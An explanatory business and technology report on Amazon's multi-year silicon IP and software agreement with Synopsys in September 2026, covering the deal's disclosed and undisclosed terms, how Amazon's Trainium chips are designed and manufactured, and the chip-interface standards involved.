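# The Amazon–Synopsys chip design agreement of September 2026

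## What Amazon and Synopsys agreed

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys, an American company that sells chip design software and ready-made designs for parts of chips, announced a multi-year agreement with Amazon worth more than $1 billion. Amazon will license designs that Synopsys adapts to Amazon's own chips, pay a royalty as well as the license fee, and use Synopsys's software more widely. Synopsys will do some of its own engineering on Amazon's cloud. In its press release, Synopsys (2026) called Amazon the "lead customer" for the adapted designs, which are a newer line of business for Synopsys than its standard designs.

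Synopsys announced the agreement on September 30, the day of its Investor Day, a meeting for shareholders and analysts in New York. Several outlets reported it the next day, and some coverage gives the announcement an October date. For example, the trade site Design & Reuse dates its copy of the release, *Synopsys and Amazon Announce Strategic, Multi-year IP Agreement for Custom Silicon*, October 1, but leaves in the original wording that Synopsys announced the deal "today".

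Synopsys shares rose 10% on October 1, according to CNA's *Synopsys shares jump on robust growth outlook, OpenAI and AWS deals* (2026), but it is hard to tell what investors thought of the Amazon deal. On the day it announced the deal, Synopsys also forecast revenue of $11.10 billion to $11.20 billion for fiscal 2027, above the $10.81 billion analysts expected, and announced a share buyback of about $1 billion and a partnership with OpenAI on an AI model for chip design.

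### The two companies and their chips

Amazon owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power from very large data centers. The industry calls companies of this scale hyperscalers. Amazon fills part of those data centers with custom silicon, or chips it designs for its own use. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of custom silicon, said in the release that the company had invested in such chips for more than a decade, and that they perform better at lower cost because Amazon designs them for exactly what its customers need.

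Synopsys mentions three families of Amazon chips. Nitro handles security, networking and storage for the cloud. Graviton is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software such as websites and databases. Trainium does the calculations for training AI models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

Synopsys supplies two main kinds of product to companies that design chips. One is electronic design automation (EDA), the software and test hardware engineers use to design and check chips. A modern chip holds tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers describe in code what the chip should do. EDA programs then turn that description into circuits, arrange and connect them on the silicon, and test whether the result will work as intended.

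The other product is silicon IP (intellectual property), a ready-made design for part of a chip, which Synopsys licenses to companies for use in their own chips. According to a Reuters report that CNA carried on the day of the announcement, the business began because many chips need the same parts, and customers found it cheaper to license them from Synopsys than to design them from scratch. A typical example is interface IP, which moves data between a chip and memory, other chips or a network.

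Licensing of this kind brought Synopsys $1.75 billion in its most recent full fiscal year, according to Reuters. The IP business is much smaller than the company's other segment, which combines EDA with the products of Ansys, a maker of physics simulation software that Synopsys had acquired a year earlier. In August, five weeks before the Amazon agreement, Synopsys (2026) reported total revenue of $2.477 billion for its third fiscal quarter and forecast about $9.7 billion for the full year. Shelagh Glaser, the chief financial officer, said that the IP business had "returned to year-over-year growth" in that quarter, so it had been shrinking not long before.

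Tape-out is the point at which a finished chip design goes to the factory. Licensed blocks have to be in the design by then, and engineers do most of their work with design software by then too, because a mistake found afterwards can require a new round of manufacturing. Volume production comes later, so a royalty that depends on it starts well after the engineering work that earns it.

### What each side supplies

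Synopsys announced an "IP agreement" in the headline of its release and added that the collaboration "also extends" to cloud services and engineering, so licensed chip blocks are the core of the arrangement.

| What changes hands | Supplier | Recipient | Payment | Synopsys's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-optimized IP | Synopsys | Amazon | License fee plus a royalty tied to production; rate undisclosed | "expands Amazon's use" |
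| EDA, simulation and AI agent software | Synopsys | Amazon | Undisclosed | "expands Amazon's use" |
| Custom AI agents for Amazon's engineers | Both companies | Amazon | Undisclosed | "plan to collaborate" |
| Faster physics simulation on Trainium and Graviton | Both companies | Synopsys, Amazon and users of the software | Undisclosed | "will work to accelerate" |
| Cloud servers, storage and Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Synopsys | Undisclosed | "is adopting" |

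Application-optimized IP is a block, or a group of blocks, adapted to one customer's workload and chip. Standards-based IP, the older kind, is a block that Synopsys builds once to a published standard and sells to many customers. Synopsys calls the standards-based business Factory 1 and the application-optimized business Factory 2. Although Amazon is the "lead customer," Synopsys said in its account of the Investor Day, *Synopsys Details Growth Strategy and Long-term Financial Model at 2026 Investor Day* (Design & Reuse, 2026), that it had already signed several customers for application-optimized IP, including Amazon.

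It is less clear what the blocks will do. Reuters noted that Synopsys had moved from common parts into more complex designs "such as computing cores", the parts of a processor that carry out instructions. Amazon seems unlikely to be buying cores, however, because Synopsys has agreed to sell its processor IP business to the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, a sale it expected to complete in the second half of 2026. Electronics Media's *Synopsys Enters Definitive Agreement with GlobalFoundries For Sale of Processor IP Solutions* reports that Synopsys will keep its libraries of basic circuits, embedded memories, interface and security IP, and subsystems, which are groups of blocks that work together. Synopsys also named its strength in interface IP as a basis of the Factory 2 business. Amazon's adapted blocks probably come from this remaining range.

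The second exchange, software, expands an existing collaboration. Synopsys said it had worked with Amazon for more than 15 years. In December 2020, for example, Synopsys (2020) announced that AWS was running VCS, a program that simulates a chip's behavior before the chip exists, on servers with Amazon's own Graviton2 processors. AWS was using it to develop and check new chips. The 2026 agreement adds simulation and analysis software and AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model plans steps, runs tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. The size of the increase is unknown because neither company has said how much Synopsys software Amazon used before.

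Synopsys and Amazon intend to work together to make Synopsys's multiphysics simulation software run faster on Amazon's Trainium and Graviton processors. This software calculates how heat, mechanical stress, electricity and fluid flow act together in a chip or a larger system. Synopsys would benefit because its customers could run the software on more hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Synopsys ink multi-year billion-dollar deal in multi-year IP agreement* pointed out that Amazon would benefit because its processors would appeal more to engineering firms with such calculations to do.

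Finally, Synopsys becomes a larger customer of Amazon. To develop its own software and chip blocks, it is adopting Amazon EC2, which rents out servers by the hour or second, along with cloud storage and Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models and building agents on them. The two companies therefore pay each other, and Tom's Hardware saw "some element of cooperative back-scratching" in the deal.

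Amazon had made a similar deal three weeks earlier. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) reported on September 8 that the chip company Qualcomm will develop several generations of custom chips with AWS and use more of Amazon's AI infrastructure, including Bedrock, for electronic design automation. In both deals, a company that sells chip technology to Amazon also agreed to run design work on Amazon's cloud.

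### Commitments and plans

The contract is not public, so the verbs in the press release are the best guide to how firmly each side is committed. Synopsys used the present tense when it wrote that the agreement "expands" the licensing of blocks and the use of its software, and that Synopsys "is adopting" EC2, storage and Bedrock. But in the summary at the top of the release, it wrote that its engineers "will also adopt" EC2 and Bedrock. The two statements about adoption are consistent if the move has begun but is not finished.

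The companies' commitment on simulation is less definite. They "will work to accelerate" the software but have set no target for how much faster it should run.

The joint work on AI in engineering is the loosest part of the agreement, as the companies only "plan to collaborate" on it. Synopsys said the work would include deploying its AI-powered design tools, simulation software and agents, and developing custom agents to help Amazon's engineers design, analyze, optimize and validate chips and systems. The deployment overlaps with Amazon's existing commitment to use Synopsys software more widely. A plausible reading is that Amazon has agreed to take more of the tools, but the companies haven't settled how much its engineers will use agents day to day or what the custom ones will do. Tom's Hardware didn't distinguish the plan from the commitment and wrote that Amazon "will deploy" the tools.

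Synopsys placed the agreement and its anticipated benefits among its forward-looking statements, the legal category for expectations that may turn out wrong, and said it had no duty to update them unless the law required it. The two most important commercial terms, the figure of more than $1 billion and the license-plus-royalty model, appear in the summary points at the top of the release but not in the paragraphs below. Synopsys wrote in the summary of "evolving to" the new model, which "aims to deliver value to both companies as production volumes grow", but did not explain how the payment works.

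### What the companies have not disclosed

Six terms that would decide the agreement's worth to either side are missing from the announcement:

- The length. "Multi-year" could mean three years or ten. If Amazon paid exactly $1 billion in equal parts over three years, and all of it for IP, the payments would come to about $330 million a year, or almost a fifth of what Synopsys's IP business earned in its last full fiscal year. Over seven years they would come to about $140 million, or 8%.
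- The royalty rate, including whether Amazon pays a fixed amount for each chip or a share of some value.
- The chips that will contain the adapted blocks.
- The division of the $1 billion between license fees, expected royalties, software and any engineering work. The companies have also not said how much of the sum Amazon must pay whatever happens.
- The amount that Synopsys will spend on Amazon's cloud, and whether the $1 billion is a figure before or after that spending.
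- Any delivery dates, whether for the first blocks, for a chip that contains them or for the faster simulation software.

Press accounts differ on what the money covers. Reuters described a deal worth more than $1 billion "to license chip design intellectual property", which would mean the whole sum is for design blocks. TradingPedia's *Synopsys Extends Rally on Cloud, AI, and Capital Moves* (2026), an article for investors, described the sum as covering licenses for both silicon IP and engineering software. Synopsys's own phrase, a "multi-year, $1B+ agreement", allows either reading. Any estimate of the new IP business depends on which reading is right, because spending on software that Amazon might have bought anyway would reduce the share due to adapted blocks.

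Accounts differ more sharply on which chips the agreement covers. TradingPedia gave the scope as "Nitro, Graviton, Trainium and other custom chips", but the release does not support this. Synopsys mentioned the three families in a sentence about the range of chips that Amazon builds. In the next sentence, on the expansion of licensing, it did not tie the blocks to any of them. Reuters reported that the two companies had not specified which AWS chips would use Synopsys's designs.

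However, Quartr's *Synopsys (SNPS) investor relations material*, an AI-written summary of the Investor Day drawn from the transcript and slides, describes a "$1B license deal for Amazon's Graviton, Trainium, and Nitro" and gives it as an example of agreements that span several generations of chips. If a Synopsys executive said this on stage, the agreement covers Amazon's main chip families and TradingPedia was right about the scope. But Quartr warns that its AI system makes mistakes, and the system could easily have combined the $1 billion with the list of chips in the release. Until the speaker's own words confirm it, the three families are only a reasonable guess at the scope.

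A regulatory filing could clarify several of these points, as filings did for the Qualcomm deal. Qualcomm disclosed that Amazon would receive a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 a share. The shares would cost Amazon about $4 billion, and Amazon gains the right to buy them in stages as it meets conditions such as purchases of Qualcomm's server chips. Synopsys announced no warrant, and no filing with the missing terms of its own agreement had been found by early December 2026. The absence of a warrant may partly explain the absence of a filing. US rules require a listed company to promptly report an important contract outside the ordinary course of business, but a license to a customer usually falls within it.

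Neither company had provided the missing details in a later statement. Synopsys is scheduled to report its next results on December 8, 2026, for the quarter that ended on October 31, which includes the first month of the agreement.

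## How Amazon gets its own chips designed and made

Amazon's engineers decide what its chips should do and design the logic. Other companies supply some of the circuit blocks, lay out the chips, and manufacture and package them. Analysts report that Synopsys was already one of those suppliers before the September 2026 agreement. How much Amazon needs to license directly from Synopsys depends on who does the rest of the work, which varies from chip to chip.

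### Why Amazon designs chips

Amazon's chip program goes back to 2015, when it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, according to the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha (2025). Annapurna is now Amazon's chip group. In December 2025 Amazon moved it out of AWS into an organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports to the chief executive, Andy Jassy. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write that this change, which gave the group its own profit-and-loss account, led to Amazon's plan to sell chips to outside buyers.

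The main reason for a cloud company to design its own chips is cost. When it buys processors, it pays the chipmaker's profit on every one, and for AI chips that profit is large. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), an article from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, so a product that costs Nvidia $1,000 to make sells for about $4,000. Amazon can't save the whole difference, because it has to pay for its own engineers, licensed blocks and design services. But many of those costs are fixed, and Amazon spreads them over a very large number of chips.

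Amazon's chip business has grown quickly. Jassy said in remarks that Amazon published that its annual revenue run rate, the current pace of sales extended over a year, passed $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter it was above $25 billion and at least doubling each year, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) again gave the figure as $25 billion at the end of October, so growth in the third quarter is hard to judge. For comparison, Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $46.0 billion for all of AWS, a pace of $184 billion a year.

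Jassy argued in the first-quarter remarks that the run rate understates the business. He estimated that sales would run at about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold this year's chips to AWS and other companies, as an ordinary chipmaker would. That estimate is less reliable than the run rate because it depends on the price Amazon would charge itself. Jassy also said customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium.

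Amazon publishes less about the number of chips. TechCrunch's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab* reported a total of 1.4 million Trainium chips over three generations, and said the AI company Anthropic was running its Claude models on more than a million Trainium2 chips. In December 2026 Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said that AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* calculated that this is more than 2 million a year. Garman's figure probably includes Nvidia chips, and AWS plans to install 2 million of those over the next two years. If it does, and if both rates hold, Amazon's own chips would account for a little over a million a year.

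Jassy said that Trainium2 offers about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells, and that Trainium3 improves on Trainium2 by another 30% to 40%. Combining the two figures gives Trainium3 an advantage of roughly 70% to 80% over the GPUs that Amazon compared with Trainium2, but Nvidia has since released faster ones. A test from outside Amazon is more useful. Xie and colleagues reported that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Jassy also claimed that Graviton has up to 40% better price-performance than x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make, and said that 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers use it.

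Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026, and within months Jassy called it "nearly fully subscribed." Trainium4 should reach data centers in the second half of 2027. Garman promised that it would have ten times Trainium3's computing power in a low-precision number format, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). A year earlier, Amazon had aimed for six times the computing power and four times the bandwidth (Hardwareluxx, *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, 2026). Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, credited part of the gain to AI agents that ran hundreds of experiments and helped make a key circuit 30% more energy-efficient (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, 2026). Amazon's own staff therefore work on individual circuits as well as the overall plan.

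Amazon is also making more kinds of chip. In December 2026 it introduced Trainium3SR, which works alongside Trainium3 when an AI model answers a request. According to Hardwareluxx, Trainium3 processes the question and the new chip generates the answer, using fast memory built into the chip. Amazon says the pair can produce up to 2,200 tokens (pieces of text) a second with its own Ergo model, compared with just over 400 for Trainium3 alone. Each additional design needs its own set of blocks, and chips with such different memory systems may not be able to share all of them.

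Sales to other companies would increase the number of chips made from these designs. According to Xie and colleagues, Jassy said in October that Amazon will sell Trainium3 to other companies' data centers in 2027. In *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, Chen (2026) linked the decision to capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips.

### How Trainium3 reached the data center

Amazon names few of its suppliers. Patel and colleagues give the most detailed account of who worked on Trainium3, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

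The work starts with a specification, which sets how much the chip must calculate, how fast it must move data and what it may cost. Patel and colleagues write that Amazon judges Trainium by performance per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes the cost of running the machines as well as buying them. Annapurna particularly emphasizes lowering that cost. Its engineers then write the code that describes the chip's logic, a stage called front-end design.

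Amazon licenses some of the parts in its chips. According to Patel and colleagues, the SerDes circuits for Trainium3's PCIe links come from Synopsys. PCIe is a common standard for connecting chips, and a SerDes takes bits travelling side by side within a chip and sends them one after another down a single fast connection. Each Trainium3 has 144 active PCIe lanes to other Trainium3 chips. Each lane carries 64 gigabits a second in each direction, so the whole chip can send about 1.2 terabytes a second and receive as much. If the report is right, Synopsys's circuits already carry the traffic between Trainium chips that run an AI model together.

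The next step is back-end, or physical, design, which turns the logic into an exact arrangement of transistors and wires. Patel and colleagues say Alchip does this for Trainium3 and also designs the package. Alchip is an ASIC vendor, a company that turns a customer's chip specification into a manufactured chip.

At tape-out, the layout becomes a set of masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. Trainium3 had two tape-outs, according to Patel and colleagues. Alchip owns the masks for the version code-named Anita and buys the chip components for it from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other version, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both, but it should earn less from Mariana, which accounts for most of the volume.

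TSMC then manufactures the chip on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometer process. In December 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that defects on N3P were falling more slowly than expected, which forced chip designers to either revise their designs or wait for the process to improve. TSMC also supplies the packaging technology, CoWoS-R, which connects processors and memory through a thin polymer layer with copper wiring. Each Trainium3 package contains two processor dies and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Amazon used Samsung memory in Trainium2 but switched to faster memory from SK Hynix and Micron for Trainium3.

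Finally, the packages go onto trays and the trays into racks. SemiAnalysis expected an air-cooled system to make up most of the 2026 supply. Each tray in that system has two Trainium3 chips, and two linked racks connect 64 chips. A denser liquid-cooled system connects 144, with one Graviton4 processor for every four Trainium3 chips. Amazon's Nitro cards link the trays to the wider network. Other companies supply the switches that pass data between Trainium chips. Amazon planned for three generations of these switches, with a Broadcom part as a backup in case the first was unavailable.

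| Job | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic | Annapurna Labs | Confirmed: Amazon showed TechCrunch the lab where the group develops Trainium |
| PCIe SerDes circuits | Synopsys, under license | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
| Physical design and package design | Alchip | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Reported by TechCrunch and Patel and colleagues |
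| Memory | SK Hynix and Micron | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
| Packaging technology | TSMC | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
| Network cards | Amazon (Nitro) | Amazon confirms that it designs Nitro; SemiAnalysis reports its use in these racks |

### Three ways to get a chip

Amazon can buy a finished chip, hire an ASIC vendor, or use customer-owned tooling, in which it runs the design itself and deals directly with IP suppliers and the factory. The "tooling" is the masks. The contracts for Amazon's chips are not public, so the entries below on ownership and failed tape-outs describe usual industry practice, except for the ownership of the Trainium3 masks, which Patel and colleagues reported.

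| | Finished chip | ASIC vendor | Customer-owned tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at Amazon | Nvidia GPUs | Trainium2, with Marvell; the Anita version of Trainium3, with Alchip | The Mariana version of Trainium3 |
| Who holds the design | The chipmaker | Amazon holds the specification and often the logic; the vendor holds the layout and masks | Amazon, except for the licensed blocks |
| Who earns the margin on each chip | The chipmaker | The vendor | Amazon keeps it, after paying its suppliers |
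| Who pays for a failed tape-out | The chipmaker | Depends on the contract and on whose mistake it was | Amazon |

The margins in the middle column vary considerably. Patel and colleagues say that Alchip and Marvell share much less profit on Trainium than Broadcom earns from its custom-chip deals, because Amazon bargains hard with its suppliers. Amazon may therefore save less by taking over an ASIC vendor's role than a company with a more expensive vendor would.

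Besides the bill for new masks, a failure can delay the chip. Marvell designed Trainium2, and Patel and colleagues report that the work took far too long and that Marvell had trouble with the layer that connects the processor to its memory. Alchip had to step in, and Amazon got its chip late, regardless of the contract's financial terms. Marvell then proposed a Trainium3 design that put the data connections on a separate piece of silicon, but lost the competition to Alchip. A failed tape-out now would be more serious, because customers have already reserved most of Trainium3's supply and much of Trainium4's.

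Amazon has the least use for a Synopsys license when it buys a finished chip from Nvidia, because Nvidia has already designed or licensed every block and included them in the price. An ASIC vendor can often supply the blocks too. Patel and colleagues believe that Trainium3 may still contain a little interface IP from Trainium2, which Marvell designed. This suggests that Marvell supplied some of its own IP for Trainium2. Using a vendor's blocks is convenient, but it ties the customer to that vendor, because the customer normally needs the vendor's permission to use them in another company's design.

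With customer-owned tooling, Amazon has to design each block itself or license it from someone else. A direct license makes it easier to replace the company that does the physical design. If Amazon holds the rights to the connection circuits, it can run another competition like the one between Marvell and Alchip and use the same circuits whoever wins. Royalties are also simpler to count, since Amazon orders the chips from the factory and knows how many it has bought.

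Amazon pays for a failed tape-out on this route, so it has good reason to choose blocks that already work in other chips. That track record is one of the main attractions of standards-based IP. Application-optimized IP offers less protection because at least part of each block is new. Amazon must expect the better fit to be worth the extra risk, or expect Synopsys to limit that risk through testing.

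### Are hyperscalers moving to customer-owned tooling?

In Synopsys' *SNPS Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Sassine Ghazi described hyperscalers as "expanding into their own chips, the COT model", where COT stands for customer-owned tooling. He said that their strategy depends on the availability of Synopsys IP, and that this is why they would consider paying for it in a new way.

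Ghazi claims both that hyperscalers are designing more of their own chips and that they are taking over the masks and supplier contracts from ASIC vendors. Amazon's figures leave little doubt that it is designing more of its own chips. But a company can do so without taking over the masks and contracts, as Amazon did when it relied on Marvell for Trainium2.

Mariana is the best evidence for the second trend at Amazon. If Patel and colleagues are right, Amazon owns the masks for most of the Trainium3 chips it uses and buys the components directly. Annapurna's separate accounts and the plan for outside sales are also consistent with the trend, since a group that sells chips has more reason to control their cost and supply. But they are weaker evidence, because many companies sell chips that an ASIC vendor helped to make.

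But Amazon has not taken over all of the work. Alchip still did the physical design for Mariana, and Patel and colleagues expected Alchip to lead the same work on both planned versions of Trainium4. This doesn't contradict Ghazi, since a company can own its masks and still hire a design house for the layout, but it shows that customer-owned tooling leaves plenty of work for ASIC vendors. Amazon also kept the Anita version, for which Alchip owns the masks.

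There is less evidence that other hyperscalers are switching to managing their own chip design. Ghazi named none on the call and did not say how many projects had switched. Patel and colleagues mention Broadcom's custom-chip deals as a more profitable alternative to working for Amazon, which suggests that ASIC vendors are still doing well elsewhere. Ghazi also has a commercial interest in claiming that hyperscalers are switching, because those that manage their own design have to buy blocks from a company like his.

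Synopsys could benefit even if the claim is false. Ghazi told analysts on the same call that the company benefits from both chip suppliers and hyperscalers, since any new chip needs design software and IP. In its Investor Day announcement, Synopsys said that its customers for application-optimized IP came from "compute, ASIC, and AI connectivity architectures". Some of the new business may therefore come through ASIC vendors or their projects. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that Amazon has moved its main AI chip a long way towards customer-owned tooling, and that others may be doing the same.

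### Amazon's other chip suppliers

Amazon's agreements with Marvell and Qualcomm suggest that it wants to keep several ways of getting chips. In December 2024 Marvell (2024) announced a five-year agreement to supply AWS with custom AI products and networking parts, including Ethernet switch chips, signal processors for optical links and copper cables, and retimers, which clean up a signal partway along its path. Marvell also agreed to do chip design work on AWS, so the Qualcomm and Synopsys deals were not Amazon's first to exchange chip technology for cloud business.

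The Marvell agreement should run until late 2029. Marvell called it "multi-generational", yet a year later Patel and colleagues reported that Marvell had lost Trainium3 to Alchip. Marvell could still sell Amazon the networking parts, and perhaps other custom chips. A long agreement with Amazon therefore doesn't guarantee Synopsys a place in each new chip.

Qualcomm's September 2026 agreement with Amazon is much larger, at least on paper. The custom chips will focus on inference, and the companies will also work on optical connections at speeds up to and beyond 1.6 terabits a second. SiliconANGLE, citing a regulatory filing, reported that Amazon's right to buy Qualcomm shares depends in part on purchases of up to $60 billion of Qualcomm products. The right expires in September 2036, according to Rigsby's *Qualcomm Lands Multi-Generation AI Chip Deal With Amazon*.

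The $60 billion is a ceiling for earning shares, and Amazon may buy far less. That figure and the $1 billion in the Synopsys agreement also cover different things. The price of a Qualcomm chip includes the silicon, the manufacturing and Qualcomm's profit, while a Synopsys license covers only the design of a block, and Amazon has to pay TSMC separately to make the chip. A license worth much less could therefore affect a similar number of chips.

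Qualcomm's role seems closest to that of an ASIC vendor, since it will develop chips around Amazon's needs and sell them to Amazon. But the companies disclosed no product names, production dates or financial terms for the custom chips, according to Pulse 2.0's *Qualcomm And Amazon Expand Multi-Generational Collaboration For Customized AI Data Center Silicon*. They also haven't said who will own the designs. Some of the chips could be Qualcomm products with modest changes, which would be closer to the finished-chip route.

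Amazon buys finished chips from Nvidia, has custom-chip agreements with Qualcomm and Marvell, and reportedly owns the masks for most of its Trainium3 supply. A Qualcomm inference chip could compete for work with Trainium, which Amazon also uses for inference. Having both gives Amazon a second source if one design is late and a stronger position in price negotiations.

No available source shows Synopsys displacing a supplier under the new agreement. The Reuters article *Synopsys, Amazon Web Services sign chip design licensing deal* (Nellis, 2026) names Arm as a competitor of Synopsys in licensing, and Graviton is an Arm-based processor. But Synopsys is giving up processor IP, so it is unlikely to be replacing Arm in Graviton. Qualcomm and Marvell overlap more, since both offer Amazon signal processors for optical links, but neither company has said that one will replace the other.

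Synopsys came closest to displacing Marvell earlier, on Trainium3. Marvell had designed Trainium2, but for the next chip Amazon reportedly licensed the PCIe circuits from Synopsys and gave the physical design to Alchip. Patel and colleagues say Marvell lost to Alchip because of its delays on Trainium2. They don't say who supplied the PCIe circuits in Trainium2, so Synopsys may not have taken over any work from Marvell.

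## The chip blocks Amazon is licensing

Neither company has named the blocks that Synopsys will adapt for Amazon. The most likely candidate is interface IP, because Synopsys is building its application-optimized business on it. In its press release, Synopsys wrote that the agreement expands Amazon's use of its IP "to include" application-optimized designs, which implies that Amazon was already licensing standard ones.

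### What a customer receives

An interface block usually has two parts, a controller and a physical layer, which engineers call the PHY. The controller carries out the communication protocol. It splits data into packets, checks incoming packets for errors, and requests retransmission of damaged ones. The PHY turns bits into voltages on a wire, and the PHY at the other end turns them back into bits.

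The supplier delivers the controller as code, in the same kind of language Amazon's engineers use to describe the rest of the chip. The customer sets options such as the number of lanes, then runs the code through its own EDA software to produce circuits for its chosen factory process. The same code can therefore go into a 3-nanometer chip and later into a 2-nanometer one.

A fast PHY is much less flexible. It comes as a finished layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and it works only on the manufacturing process the supplier drew it for. The customer places it near the edge of the chip without changing its internal design. The supplier also provides models of the block's size, timing and power, which the customer's software needs to check the whole chip, and usually a report of measurements from a test chip.

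Customers also need to test the interface before their chip exists. Suppliers sell models that imitate the device at the other end of the link, so that engineers can simulate both sides. Synopsys (2026) offers Interface Protocol Kits for its HAPS prototyping systems, which imitate an unfinished chip in hardware so that programmers can start on the software. After delivery, the supplier's engineers help with the package, the circuit board and faults in the first chips. Suppliers can also sell this help as a separate product. In its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2025, Synopsys (2025) listed "IP implementation services" as part of its IP business.

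A company with strong digital engineers may design its own controller and license only the PHY. Amazon may have done this for Trainium3, because the SerDes circuits it reportedly licensed from Synopsys are part of the PHY.

### From memory to the network

Data in an AI accelerator such as Trainium starts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the current version, HBM4, in April 2025. According to its announcement on Business Wire, an HBM4 stack can send 8 gigabits a second over each of 2,048 connections, or about 2 terabytes a second in total. The previous version, HBM3E, has half as many connections and a bandwidth of a little over 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Siemens (2026), another supplier of chip design software.

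Trainium3 has four HBM3E stacks, which together supply about 4.9 terabytes a second. In December 2026 Amazon raised its target for Trainium4 from four times that bandwidth to five times, or almost 25 terabytes a second. If Trainium4 uses HBM4, it would need twelve stacks at 8 gigabits a second per connection, but only eight at 12.8 gigabits, the highest speed Siemens lists. Each extra stack adds cost and takes up room in the package, so Amazon has good reason to want a memory interface that runs well above 8 gigabits.

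Data also has to cross from one processor die to another in the same package. Designers split large processors into several dies because factory equipment limits the size of a single die, and because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is the main open standard for connecting them. Version 3.0, which the UCIe Consortium published in August 2025, allows 64 gigabits a second per lane. In the densest packages, a standard module has 64 lanes in each direction, so it can carry 512 gigabytes a second each way. Trainium3 has two processor dies and needs such a link, but Amazon designs both and doesn't have to follow a public standard.

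Trainium3 uses PCIe to connect separate chips. PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the standard, published version 7.0 in June 2025 with a speed of 128 gigabits a second per lane. Trainium3's 144 lanes run at half that speed, so the same number of PCIe 7.0 lanes would carry about 2.3 terabytes a second each way instead of 1.2. Amazon said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion, a competitor to PCIe that opens Nvidia's chip-to-chip link to other companies' processors. Amazon would need a different block for that link.

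Data that leaves the group of linked chips travels over a network, usually Ethernet. The IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the Ethernet standard, has been working on a version that carries 200 gigabits a second per lane and up to 1.6 terabits a second per port. Suppliers sell the matching circuits as 224G, a higher number because each lane also carries error-correction bits. Amazon's racks connect to the wider network through Nitro cards, so an Ethernet block would more likely go into Nitro than into Trainium.

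| Crossing | Standard | Speed per lane | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to processor die | HBM4 (JEDEC) | 8 Gb/s | 2 TB/s for one stack, reads and writes combined |
| Die to neighboring die | UCIe 3.0 (UCIe Consortium) | Up to 64 Gb/s | 512 GB/s each way for a 64-lane module |
| Chip to chip | PCIe 7.0 (PCI-SIG) | 128 Gb/s | 256 GB/s each way for 16 lanes |
| Chip to network | Ethernet (IEEE 802.3dj) | 200 Gb/s | 200 GB/s each way for an eight-lane port |

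These are raw rates, and useful data moves a little more slowly. The speed per lane rises with distance because the number of possible connections falls. Wires inside a package are a few millimeters long and sit very close together, so HBM can use thousands of slow ones. A circuit board has room for far fewer, so each has to be fast. Each lane of a 16-lane PCIe 7.0 link runs 16 times as fast as an HBM4 connection, but the whole link carries only an eighth as much data each way as one memory stack and uses more energy per bit.

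### Why companies license these blocks

Amazon employs enough chip designers to attempt such blocks itself. The digital parts would be manageable, but the PHY is largely analog, meaning its circuits work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. PCIe 7.0 uses four voltage levels, so each signal carries two bits. At 128 gigabits a second, a signal lasts less than 16 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and travels two or three millimeters along a circuit board in that time. A 30-centimeter connection therefore carries more than a hundred signals at once. They weaken and blur together on the way, and the receiver has to separate them.

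EDA software can turn code into digital circuits automatically. Analog circuits have traditionally taken far more manual work, followed by a test chip to check the simulations.

A good PHY also doesn't stay useful for long. Transistors behave differently on each new process, and the rules for laying them out change too, so the supplier has to redraw the block and test it again. It has to do the same when a customer moves to another factory. In May 2026, Synopsys (2026) listed UCIe, PCIe 7.0 and 224G blocks that it had fitted to Samsung's processes, but a customer could not take those layouts to TSMC. Every customer needs such blocks from some supplier to start on a new process or at a new factory. Ghazi told analysts on Synopsys's second-quarter call that no customer can do so without Synopsys IP, which is an overstatement because other companies also sell these blocks.

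A specialist can spread the cost of each new version over many customers, while Amazon would have to recover it from its own chips. That is easier now that Amazon probably makes a million or more Trainium chips a year, but Amazon would still need an analog team for each type of link and new work for each manufacturing process.

Amazon's chips also have to work with other companies' products. SK Hynix and Micron make the memory for Trainium3, other suppliers provide the switches, and Marvell agreed in 2024 to supply PCIe retimers. The companies build to written standards, but engineers can interpret a standard differently, and two compliant products may still fail to connect at full speed. A block that already works in many other systems is less likely to have this problem. Arm, which licenses the processor designs behind Graviton, arranged access to a range of Synopsys blocks in 2023. Synopsys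 (2023) said that Arm would test how well the blocks worked with its processors, both before chips existed and in demonstration systems.

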